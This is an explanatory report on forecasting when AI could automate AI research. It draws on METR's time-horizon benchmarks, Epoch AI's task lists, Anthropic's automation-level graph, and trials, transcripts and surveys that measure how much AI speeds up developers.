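Most of METR's tasks resemble exam questions more than research projects. The instructions explain what to produce, and a program scores the answer. AI companies can train models on tasks like these by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and gets a reward when it succeeds. This is much harder when success is hard to define or takes months to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction.

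Recent gains may therefore be narrower than the trend suggests. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that show faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. METR drew a similar distinction when it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its performance in a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

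In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt considers software tasks that are easy to check and don't need new ideas, such as writing a replacement for an existing program. Greenblatt estimated that, as of 1 March, the best public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on these tasks, about 20 times longer than on METR's suite. Greenblatt had expected a factor of only four. So even METR's tasks, which a program can score, greatly understate what AI can do when it can easily check its own work.

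The explanation is that an AI can write its own tests and keep changing its solution until it passes them. The next round of tests will probably expose a bad decision. On other tasks, a bad decision may go unnoticed and ruin everything built on it.

Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that would each take a person 3 to 30 years. The AIs did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them with little human help, though the code was poor. They did much worse on an AI research task that involved improving something already well optimised, making between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, because they mostly made small adjustments instead of finding good ideas. These are one person's estimates from a handful of projects, but imprecise judgement alone can't explain the gap between months and days.

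Greenblatt thinks that only a small part of today's AI research falls into the easily checked category. This part includes writing efficient code for a precisely specified experiment, building internal tools, and testing prompts against a cheap benchmark. Most other research needs either expensive training runs to check an idea or good judgement to choose it and interpret the results. He therefore expects excellent performance on easily checked tasks to give a moderate speedup before labs run into another bottleneck. But AI had done better than he expected, so he raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

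### Tasks from inside the labs

AI does well on work it can check, but in November OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own staff than on METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared company data with time horizons inferred from the same models' ECI scores. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

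Greenblatt had estimated that the gap between METR's tasks and randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies was a factor of only two or three. Part of the disagreement may come from Naam's use of an 80% success rate, which is sensitive to requests that no AI or person could fulfil. If more than a fifth of employees' requests were impossible, AI could never succeed at 80% of them, however short the tasks. Naam discusses this possible objection. The comparison also relies on converting ECI scores into time horizons, which adds error.

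Whether the gap is growing matters more for forecasts than its exact size. If AI's horizon on real work stayed 33 times shorter than on the benchmark, it would lag by about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's trend implied. If that continued, the lag would get longer every year. Greenblatt saw no rapid growth in the gap in the spring. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish whether the gap is growing, but they are the most direct evidence so far against applying METR's doubling time to real research.

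### From half the time to nearly always

An AI that fails half the time can still be very useful if a person can quickly discard the failures. When nobody checks its work, it needs to be much more reliable, especially if later steps build on earlier ones.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. On a logistic curve through those two points, GPT-5 reaches 90% success only on tasks of about nine minutes. The 50% horizon is thus more than five times the 80% horizon and about fifteen times the 90% one.

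If later models have curves of the same shape and horizons double every 3.6 months, these ratios imply that AI will reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about nine months after it reaches 50%, and 90% about fourteen months after it reaches 50%. At the original seven-month doubling time, the delays would be about a year and a half and a little over two years. The gap between the 50% and 90% horizons can be much wider outside METR's suite. For easily checked software tasks, Greenblatt expected 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but 90% horizons of more like hours or days.

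### Is a project more than its tasks?

Steve Newman, a software engineer who helped create Google Docs, doubts that mastering shorter tasks prepares AI for large projects. In *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* (Second Thoughts, 2025), he argues that people learn things from one part of a project that they need in another. An engineer who writes a piece of code also understands the problem better afterward, and may find a new way to test the system or a reason to rethink the whole design. If a separate AI agent writes that code and then loses its memory, the project loses that knowledge.

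Newman bases much of this on two of his own projects. Three people built the first version of Google Docs in about four months, fixing problems as they arose and keeping the whole system in their heads. Scalyr, a company whose product analysed huge volumes of log data, took roughly 100 person-years. Newman had to find single changes that would prevent whole categories of faults there, and plan a multi-year change of strategy after the largest customer left. He writes that skills that were enough for Google Docs would have been "utterly inadequate" for Scalyr.

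The essay also quotes a reply to this view from an unpublished forecast. According to the reply, once an AI can break a hard task into parts, make plans, and notice and correct its mistakes, it can handle longer tasks by applying the same skills repeatedly. Each doubling of the horizon would then be easier than the last, a pattern forecasters call superexponential growth, and an AI that could manage a month's work might soon manage a project of any length.

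Greenblatt's results support the reply for software that an AI can easily test. Time horizons on such software tasks seem to be growing superexponentially, which Greenblatt attributes to AIs noticing and recovering from their own mistakes. If AIs got better at recovering from errors as they worked, their risk of failure should fall the further they got into a task, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports no evidence of such a decline in about 64,000 of METR's runs. This conclusion assumes that an AI partway through a long task behaves as it would on a shorter one. That assumption failed in a separate test with two open models, so the finding is only weak evidence against the reply.

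An AI also has to recognise its errors before it can correct them. A programmer learns from a failed test within seconds that something is wrong, but Scalyr's founders needed months of discussion to decide on a new strategy and far longer to learn whether it was right. Newman's argument is therefore strongest for projects with slow or ambiguous feedback, including research that depends on large training runs.

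Newman concludes that AI won't have automated software engineering until it can lead projects of 100 person-years or more. Starting from the two-hour horizons of 2025, he calculated that AI would be able to handle projects this large around the start of 2035 if horizons doubled every seven months, and in the early 2030s if they doubled every four. One commenter on the essay, who does research on language models, said that research projects in the field take three or four months on average and rarely more than nine. On that view, AI research is easier to automate than software engineering as a whole. But the leader of a research programme also has to coordinate many such projects, and Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Newman quotes, says that training language models now involves much more of this work.

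The choice of project length makes a difference of about three years to the forecast. The dates below start from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 and assume a 3.6-month doubling time, 2,000 working hours a year and the same gap between 50% and 80% success as GPT-5 had:

| Length of project | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| 4 months | Early 2028 | Late 2028 |
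| 1 person-year | Mid-2028 | Spring 2029 |
| 100 person-years | Mid-2030 | Spring 2031 |

Newman wrote that OpenAI's goal of having a "true automated AI researcher" able to deliver larger research projects by March 2028 was plainly inconsistent with the trend, but it no longer is. At the current rate, the 50% horizon will be about five months by then, longer than the average research project the commenter described. But that projection is for well-specified tasks that are easy to score. On the companies' own tasks, Naam's comparison would put a five-month horizon at least a year and a half later, and possibly much later if the gap keeps growing.

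## Lists of the tasks that make up AI research

A time horizon measures the length of the tasks AI can complete. Forecasters also need to know which parts of a researcher's job those tasks resemble, which requires a description of the job. Epoch AI has tried to describe it twice, first by interviewing researchers and then by compiling a list of tasks. Anthropic has since published figures on how much of its own research Claude leads, and forecasters have extrapolated them much as they extrapolate time horizons.

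### Eight researchers' predictions

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work and how much of it AI might take over. Their work fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying others' work. The interviewees thought writing prototype code, debugging and monitoring training runs would be easiest to automate. They thought choosing research directions and interpreting results would be hardest, because both require deep reasoning in unfamiliar situations. They were unsure about tasks in between, such as planning an experiment in detail or making an established system more efficient.

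All eight interviewees expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation, but they disagreed about how large the effect would be. Two predicted that AI agents would write code and run experiments from a researcher's plain-language description, which could automate half or more of their current work. Two others expected only a modest effect. One interviewee called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

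The researchers predicted the order in which tasks would be automated much better than the speed of automation. Even the optimists predicted too late a date, and less than two years later Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code.

One interviewee also warned that the number of hours AI saves may be a poor guide to its effect on research. High-level planning takes little of a researcher's time but is crucial to whether a project succeeds, while monitoring training runs takes a lot of time and is often repetitive. Owen suggested measuring how long researchers spend on each task, but was also cautious about rating tasks by how suitable they are for automation. Economists have long used such ratings to predict automation, but in past waves the ratings explained perhaps 1–10% of the changes in hiring and wages.

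### Epoch AI's list

Epoch AI modelled its 2026 list on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs and the tasks they involve. Economists use O\*NET to estimate how many workers AI might affect, but its descriptions are too broad for tracking AI research. The entry closest to a frontier lab researcher's job is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first task, analysing problems and developing solutions involving computer hardware and software, covers almost everything an AI engineer does.

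The compilers split a task if they thought AI might automate some parts of it much earlier than others. They divided work that requires research taste especially finely, since people disagree about how soon AI will acquire that taste. They grouped the tasks into six categories that follow the research cycle, each with its own inputs and outputs. They also considered sorting the tasks by stage of training, but work such as writing experiment code would then have appeared several times.

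The fourth category, "Run", shows how much variety a single category contains. Its input could be a benchmark with all the supporting software, and its output a set of final results. It has three parts:

- Monitoring runs. Staff watch training and evaluation runs in progress, catch problems as they appear and get the run back on course. Owen's interviewees described checking logs, spotting faults in the cluster and fixing errors.
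- Operating the hardware. Staff keep large clusters of chips healthy and busy, and get them working again quickly after a failure.
- Keeping the service reliable. Staff make sure that the models customers use stay stable and fast.

These parts differ in how easily AI could automate them and in how they matter to research. Owen's interviewees expected AI to take over monitoring fairly easily, but were unsure whether it could organise training across many machines, partly because training data leave out many of the details. Serving customers reliably keeps a lab in business, but a lab could automate that work completely without finding new ideas any faster.

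The compilers rated each task from 0 to 5 for how much they thought current AI automates it:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Adds nothing |
| 1 | Is occasionally convenient, for example for looking something up |
| 2 (assists) | Speeds up parts of the task while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 (collaborates) | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 (leads) | Does most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
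| 5 (autonomous) | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective and would like better ones, perhaps from benchmarks that labs run internally. It also suggests surveying researchers about each task, or using the list to classify logs of how a lab's staff use AI. A forecaster can't extrapolate a trend from one round of ratings, but Epoch AI hopes that repeating an improved version over time would make this possible.

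### Anthropic's graph

Three months later, Anthropic published something close to that. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power. A graph for the first of these shows how the percentage of research and development tasks at each level of automation has changed over time. The levels closely resemble Epoch AI's. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company wants to detect a shift from AI that "collaborates" to AI that "leads" and makes more consequential decisions, such as setting the direction of research.

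Anthropic's graph shows the share of its AI R&D work that Claude "leads" rising from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, sensibly kept the quotation marks around "leads", since the word could suggest that Claude sets the direction for a quarter of the company's research. On Epoch AI's scale, it would mean that a person asks for something, Claude does most of the work, and the person checks it. Anthropic's graph shows 0% at the highest level, full autonomy.

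The graph covers tasks that cannot be scored automatically, but Anthropic is measuring itself, and its judgements about who "led" a task could be wrong. The company plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data, partly so they can monitor these metrics.

The 26% is also a poor guide to labour uplift. Suppose the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of people's working time and now take them a tenth as long. The uplift would be 1 / (0.74 + 0.026), or about 1.3x, if Claude saved them no time on the rest of their work, and about 2.5x if it also halved the time they spent on that work.

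Most of the early gains must have come from tasks that Claude didn't lead. Claude led 1% of the work in March, and doing that share without human help would alone have given an uplift of only 1.01x, far below even Greenblatt's cautious guess of 1.55x for April. The share of work that AI leads may therefore be a better measure of how close a lab is to working without people than of how much faster its people work now.

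### Turning the list into a forecast

Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extends Anthropic's data to project that near-full automation is plausible by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) extends the automation levels and gets a similar date, late 2027, for a Superhuman AI Researcher. It defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

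The forecast dates depend on the assumed shape of the curve. The share of work that Claude leads rose by 25 percentage points in five months. If it keeps rising by five points a month, it will pass 50% in January 2027, 90% in September and 100% in November, close to the dates that Todd and the AI Futures Project found. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the share nears 100%. A logistic curve through the same two figures passes 50% around the start of October 2026 and 90% around the start of 2027. Exponential growth would have taken the share to 100% in October 2026, which is implausible given that METR still thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

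For early December 2026, the straight line gives about 44% and the S-curve about 80%, so one more reading from Anthropic would do a lot to show which fits better. Until then, much of the forecast depends on which curve the forecaster chooses. Todd notes that the result agrees with those of other methods, but this is weaker support than it seems because several of the other forecasts also depend on evidence from Anthropic.

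A bigger problem is that the graph mostly tracks progress toward the wrong endpoint. If Claude led 100% of tasks, people would still supervise all of them. If supervision took a tenth of the time the work used to take, labour uplift would be 10x. That would be enormous, but the lab would still depend on its staff, whereas a Superhuman AI Researcher could do without them. Getting there requires full autonomy, and the line for full autonomy has stayed at zero, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

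The zero isn't strong evidence that autonomy is far away, because the share of tasks that Claude leads rose from almost zero in March to a quarter five months later. Lifland and colleagues also point out that their extrapolation leaves out any speedup from automation, which would make the date earlier.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan welcomed Anthropic's openness but doesn't think the graph implies that an intelligence explosion is close. He argues that handing a task to AI is different from automating it, and that automating every task is different from automating the whole process or making progress faster. His main evidence is software engineering, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers. These companies release software moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. Narayanan expects something similar as the share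 of tasks AI leads approaches 100%.

Narayanan adds that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, since researchers who all consult the same models may end up with the same ideas. He thinks it is too early to tell whether this will hurt companies that rely on AI-led research.

The software precedent is useful, but it may not transfer well to a frontier lab. An ordinary software company must wait for customers to want what it builds, whereas a lab can test a new training method and use it in the next model. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing at roughly twice its earlier rate, which also suggests that AI assistance is improving the final product there. Narayanan's distinctions still hold, because METR needed evidence from outside the graph to find that out.

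### Two labs with the same average

A simple average of the ratings on a task list can be almost useless for estimating uplift, because it ignores how much time each task takes. For example, two labs might each divide their research into ten tasks, with AI leading nine (rated 4) and contributing nothing to the tenth (rated 0). Both labs would average 3.6, even if the unautomated task used to take 30% of researchers' time at Lab A and 2% at Lab B.

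If people again spend a tenth of the old time on tasks AI leads, Lab A's researchers need 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.1, or 37%, of the time they used to, an uplift of 2.7x. Lab B's researchers need 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1, or about 12%, an uplift of 8.5x. With Greenblatt's exponents, unchanged experiment compute and software supplying half of progress, the overall pace becomes 1.4x the old pace at Lab A and 2.1x at Lab B.

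The labs grow further apart when a better model arrives. If it does the nine tasks with no human help at all, their ratings rise to 5 and both averages to 4.5:

| | Time the unautomated task used to take | Uplift at an average of 3.6 | Uplift at an average of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 30% | 2.7x | 3.3x |
| Lab B | 2% | 8.5x | 50x |

Lab A gains very little from the new model because its researchers were already spending most of their time on the task that AI can't do. This is Amdahl's law again, and an unweighted average hides it. The average also counts a rise from 0 to 1 as much as a rise from 4 to 5, although at a rating of 1 people work much as they did before, and at 5 they hardly work on the task at all.

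Weighting each task by the time it takes would distinguish Lab A from Lab B, but it would underweight tasks that take little time and hold up everything else. An engineer may need only ten minutes to approve a large training run, but if the request arrives on Friday evening, the chips could sit idle until Monday. A weight of ten minutes greatly understates the value of automating that approval.

Choosing a research direction is even harder to weigh. Suppose it is the task that takes 2% of the time at Lab B, and the lab hands it to an AI with poor research taste. The automated share rises to 100%, but the lab now runs thousands of well-executed experiments on questions that don't matter. Anthropic argues that this should worry forecasters less than they might think, because big new ideas in AI arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing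 it. It estimates that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If the figure were 5% and Claude did the other 95% unaided, labour uplift would reach 20x with people still making every choice of direction. The argument is plausible for gradual improvements to a known method, but a list of tasks can't confirm it, because it doesn't show how much a better choice of direction would have helped.

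### Work that isn't on the list

Automation also creates work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August AI agents were working six hours interactively for every hour worked by employees. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. They turned to building tools to see what the agents were doing and monitoring the processes the agents ran, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work".

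This work would have taken up little space on any list from 2024. A forecaster who keeps using an old list could therefore see the share of its tasks that AI can do approach 100% while researchers remain as busy as ever. Narayanan expects this to last because once people understand a piece of work well enough to specify it as a task, they can hand it to AI. What remains for them is the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to describe. If he is right, the remaining human work will always be underrepresented on the list.

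AI could eventually do the remaining work too, since people can describe much of their meta-work and a lab can ask other agents to monitor the first agents. But a forecast should include the time it takes for each round of new tasks to appear and for AI to learn them, which an extrapolation of the old list leaves out.

Updating the list causes a different problem, because adding new tasks can raise AI's share of the work even if AI takes over none of the old ones. Suppose people lead all 100 hours of a lab's weekly research work. The lab then sets agents to clear up old faults that nobody would otherwise have touched, which would take a person 35 hours. AI now leads 35 of 135 hours, or 26%. Claude's 800 fixes in April were work of this kind. To separate added work from work taken over from people, a lab would need to track both a fixed list, which shows how much of the old job AI has taken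 over, and a current one, which shows what its people still have to do.

A list can also make full automation look further away than it is. Epoch AI gives the example of memos that summarise an experiment's main results. Human researchers need them, but AIs may have other ways of passing on what they learned, so an AI that writes bad memos might still be an excellent researcher. The same could be true of larger parts of the job, such as choosing experiments. People choose carefully because they have time for only a few, but with enough computing power, AIs might make up for weaker judgement by trying far more ideas. In one of Anthropic's safety projects, two researchers worked for about a week, while a group of Claude agents spent 800 cumulative hours on the same problem, testing hypotheses and sharing results with each other.

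How far AIs can rely on testing many ideas, rather than judging which are promising, depends on what each test costs. A lab can try a thousand ideas on a small model but can afford very few full-sized training runs, so someone has to choose which ideas get one. Epoch AI acknowledges that forecasters would need to know which tasks AI must automate to set off an intelligence explosion. If AIs find another way to improve models, some tasks could keep a rating of 0 long after progress has stopped depending on them.

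## Trials and surveys of how much AI speeds up developers

A list of tasks shows how much of the work AI does, but labour uplift also depends on how long people spend prompting AI, waiting for it and fixing what it produces. The most direct way to measure uplift is to time people working with and without AI. METR did this with software developers in early 2025 and found that AI slowed them down. It began a repeat that August, which was difficult to run because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Researchers have since turned to transcripts, surveys and records of finished code, which are easier to collect but harder to interpret.

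### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to open-source projects. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

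Earlier field experiments had counted things like lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). These counts can go up without anyone getting more done, because AI may write longer code and developers may split their work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the tasks before the coin flip and measuring how long they took.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of +2% to +39%. On this work, AI therefore gave a labour uplift of 1 / 1.19, or about 0.84x. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts predicted even larger cuts, averaging 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning experts. The developers were fairly good at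 judging which tasks would take longest, so their error was specific to the effect of AI.

Screen recordings show that when the developers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them and doing nothing visible.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects so well that AI could help them little, and it slowed them most on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex. AI's suggestions were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of them, and most reported making major changes to clean up the code. AI also lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. Finally, developers who overestimate how much AI helps will keep using it when it doesn't.

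The evidence went against six other explanations, including the idea that the developers were using outdated models or an unfamiliar editor. The remaining ten are unresolved, and the trial was too small to separate them. For example, some developers may have accepted slower work because it took less effort. Heavy AI users may also have been less likely to sign up, and this problem became much worse when the trial was repeated. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may help much more.

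### Why a one-hour horizon didn't save time

The slowdown seemed to conflict with METR's own time-horizon data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour, so it should have been able to do many of these tasks alone. In August 2025, METR (2025) had it try 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects, which had taken people 1.3 hours on average. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, close to what its horizon implied. But when METR reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand, none was ready to merge. The four that passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had problems with documentation and formatting. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix a solution that had passed, and 42 minutes on average across all 15.

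AI with a one-hour horizon can still slow a developer down. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and the developer first spends 20 minutes prompting AI and checking its answer. If AI succeeds half the time and the developer does the task by hand when it fails, the task takes either 20 or 80 minutes, for an average of 50, which saves 17%. But if every success also needs 26 minutes of fixing, the average rises to 63 minutes, 5% slower than working without AI. Raising the success rate to 90% would cut the average to 49 minutes, and also eliminating the fixing would cut it to 26.

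So the time horizon and the slowdown can both be right. Automatic scoring leaves out much of the work needed to make a solution acceptable, and large, mature projects require an unusual amount of that work. METR also used a fairly basic agent and thought a better one might close some of the gap.

### The repeat, and why METR doesn't trust it

METR (2026) repeated the study with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, many of them from smaller and newer projects. By then developers had begun to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task instead of suggesting pieces of code. The 57 developers supplied more than 800 tasks.

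| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with AI having no effect. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, mostly because of what the developers said in interviews, but it calls the measured size of the speedup unreliable.

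The main problem was that a growing number of developers refused to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more selective.

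To see how this affects the estimate, suppose Ana and Ben each have ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves Ben no time. It saves Ana 10% of the time on six of her tasks and 80% on the other four.

| Work in the trial | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 tasks | 40 | 32.4 | 19% |
| Ana holds back the four tasks where AI helps most | 32 | 30.8 | 4% |
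| Ana refuses to take part | 20 | 20 | 0% |

AI is equally useful in all three rows. A better AI can even reduce the measured saving. If it saved Ana 80% on a fifth task and she held that one back too, the true saving would rise from 19% to 22.5%, while the measured saving would fall from 3.8% to 3.3%.

The real data show some sign of this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which are the tasks they had most reason to hold back.

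Other problems made the result less clear. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who ran an agent in the background while doing something else found it hard to report how long each task took. Some developers also said the quality of their work differed with and without AI.

METR concludes that its figures are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. It believes that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. But the missing developers are the ones who rely on AI most, and they probably work more like frontier lab staff than the others do, so a lower bound of 4% or 18% rules out very little.

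### Faster at which tasks?

People with AI choose different work, so even a perfect trial would leave open which tasks to time. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes three quantities. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the work people did before they had it. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer the work they do now would take without it. Uplift in value, the closest of the three to labour uplift, compares the value of the two sets of work.

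In METR's example, an engineer has eight hours a day to write documents, which take one hour each, and pull requests, which take five hours each. AI cuts a pull request to one hour and doesn't help with documents. The value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so the engineer needs some of both and does best by splitting the day evenly. The engineer then completes 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests without AI, and 4 of each with it.

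- Old tasks: the original day's work would now take 4.8 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 1.67x.
- Value: the day's output rises from √(4 × 0.8), or 1.79, to √(4 × 4), or 4, an uplift of 2.24x.
- New tasks: the new day's work would take 24 hours without AI instead of 8, an uplift of 3x.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove in *Formal Uplift* that this order always holds, with uplift in value between the old-task and new-task figures, if people choose their tasks to get the most value from their time and if doubling all the work doubles its value. The old-task figure understates uplift in value because it ignores the benefit of switching to work that AI has made quicker. The new-task figure overstates it because people would not have chosen that work without AI.

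The gap can be very large when AI does a task in almost no time that once took very long. METR calls such work a "Cadillac task" if it is worth little and people do it only because it now takes so little time. One of the two economists began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Each app would once have taken months, so the gain measured in time was huge, but the economist had never before thought the apps worth building. Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that this partly explains why workers report being 2 to 10 times more productive while economic growth remains modest.

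The proof assumes that people know how much AI helps them on each task, but the developers in the 2025 trial did not. They were free to work without AI, so they could have avoided the slowdown if they had known AI's effect. When people misjudge AI this badly, the upper and lower bounds may not hold. The bounds are still useful for interpreting studies that look only at work people chose to do with AI.

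### Estimating the time from transcripts

METR's Amy Deng tried to measure uplift without asking anyone to give up AI. METR collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results by hand. Deng divided that estimate by the time the person spent, which she estimated by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. The ratio ranged from about 1.5x to about 13x across the seven people.

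This is uplift on new tasks, so it gives an upper bound. In a sample of eight pull requests, 47% of the estimated time was for work that the staff member wouldn't have done without AI. If that work had been worthless, a ratio of 4x would have meant an uplift in value of only about 2.1x. The transcripts also leave out everything people do without Claude Code. Someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings has an overall uplift of 2.5x.

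Deng calls it a "soft" upper bound because the model's estimates are uncertain. In 34 test cases, they were typically within a factor of two or three of human estimates, and usually too high. When several staff members estimated their own savings, every answer was below the figure from the transcripts. The bound could also be too low for someone who gets even more from AI on work outside Claude Code, but Deng doubts this applied to these seven people.

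The person with the highest ratio ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR's trials randomised tasks one at a time, so they may have missed some of the gains from running agents in parallel. The extra agents may also have done mostly low-value work.

### OpenAI's Codex repository

Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to the public record of code changes to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three language models estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken one engineer without AI, then added up the estimates for each day on which one of 41 core contributors worked.

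| Quarter | Days worked | Days with 12 or more hours of estimated work | Days with 24 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

By spring 2026, a contributor merged more work on one day in twelve than an unaided engineer could have done in 24 hours. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, for the same reason as with the transcripts: without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something different.

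The trend in these estimates is more informative than their level. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, so a day estimated at 24 hours of work may have been a long but ordinary one. If the models' errors stayed the same over time, the rise since late 2025 is still real. But the models might overestimate the work behind longer code, and in the 2025 trial developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI. If agents have made code more verbose over time, that could explain some of the rise.

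### Asking people

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent thought their recent work would have taken three times as long without AI. On three questions about value, such as how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work, the median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x. The gap is consistent with people using AI partly for work they would otherwise skip.

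On one of the value questions, the median respondent put their uplift at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. By Amdahl's law, this is equivalent to AI doing 23%, 50% and 60% of their work instantly. Respondents therefore expected automation to advance much less in the next year than in the previous one, although they answered before the summer and autumn models came out.

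If everyone answered accurately, the speed question would give an upper bound on uplift and the value questions would give the true figure. There are good reasons to think the answers are too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed cold responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR examined seven people who reported value gains of at least 10x on two or more questions. It could check the public output of two, and is confident that both exaggerated. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial.

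That trial can be used to make a crude correction to the survey. The developers believed AI had reduced their time to 0.80 of normal when it had increased it to 1.19, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the survey's medians by 1.5 gives an uplift of about 0.9x in March 2025, close to the 0.84x that METR measured, and 1.3x in March 2026. The error may have changed as people gained experience, but if it stayed the same, it would not affect the growth rate. The respondents' uplift rose by about half in a year, and the ten developers who took part in both trials improved by 45% between them. This agreement could easily be luck, because the trials' intervals are so wide.

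### Evidence since the summer

The largest recent study comes from Microsoft. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of engineers from January to April 2026, as the company introduced Claude Code and a similar tool from GitHub. Engineers who adopted the agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted all four months.

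That 24% could overstate or understate labour uplift. Microsoft didn't assign the agents at random, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers allowed for differences between engineers who adopted the agents and those who didn't. The extra pull requests may have been less valuable than the usual ones, which would make the figure too high. But Microsoft's engineers already had AI in their code editors, and the 24% leaves out whatever they gained from that.

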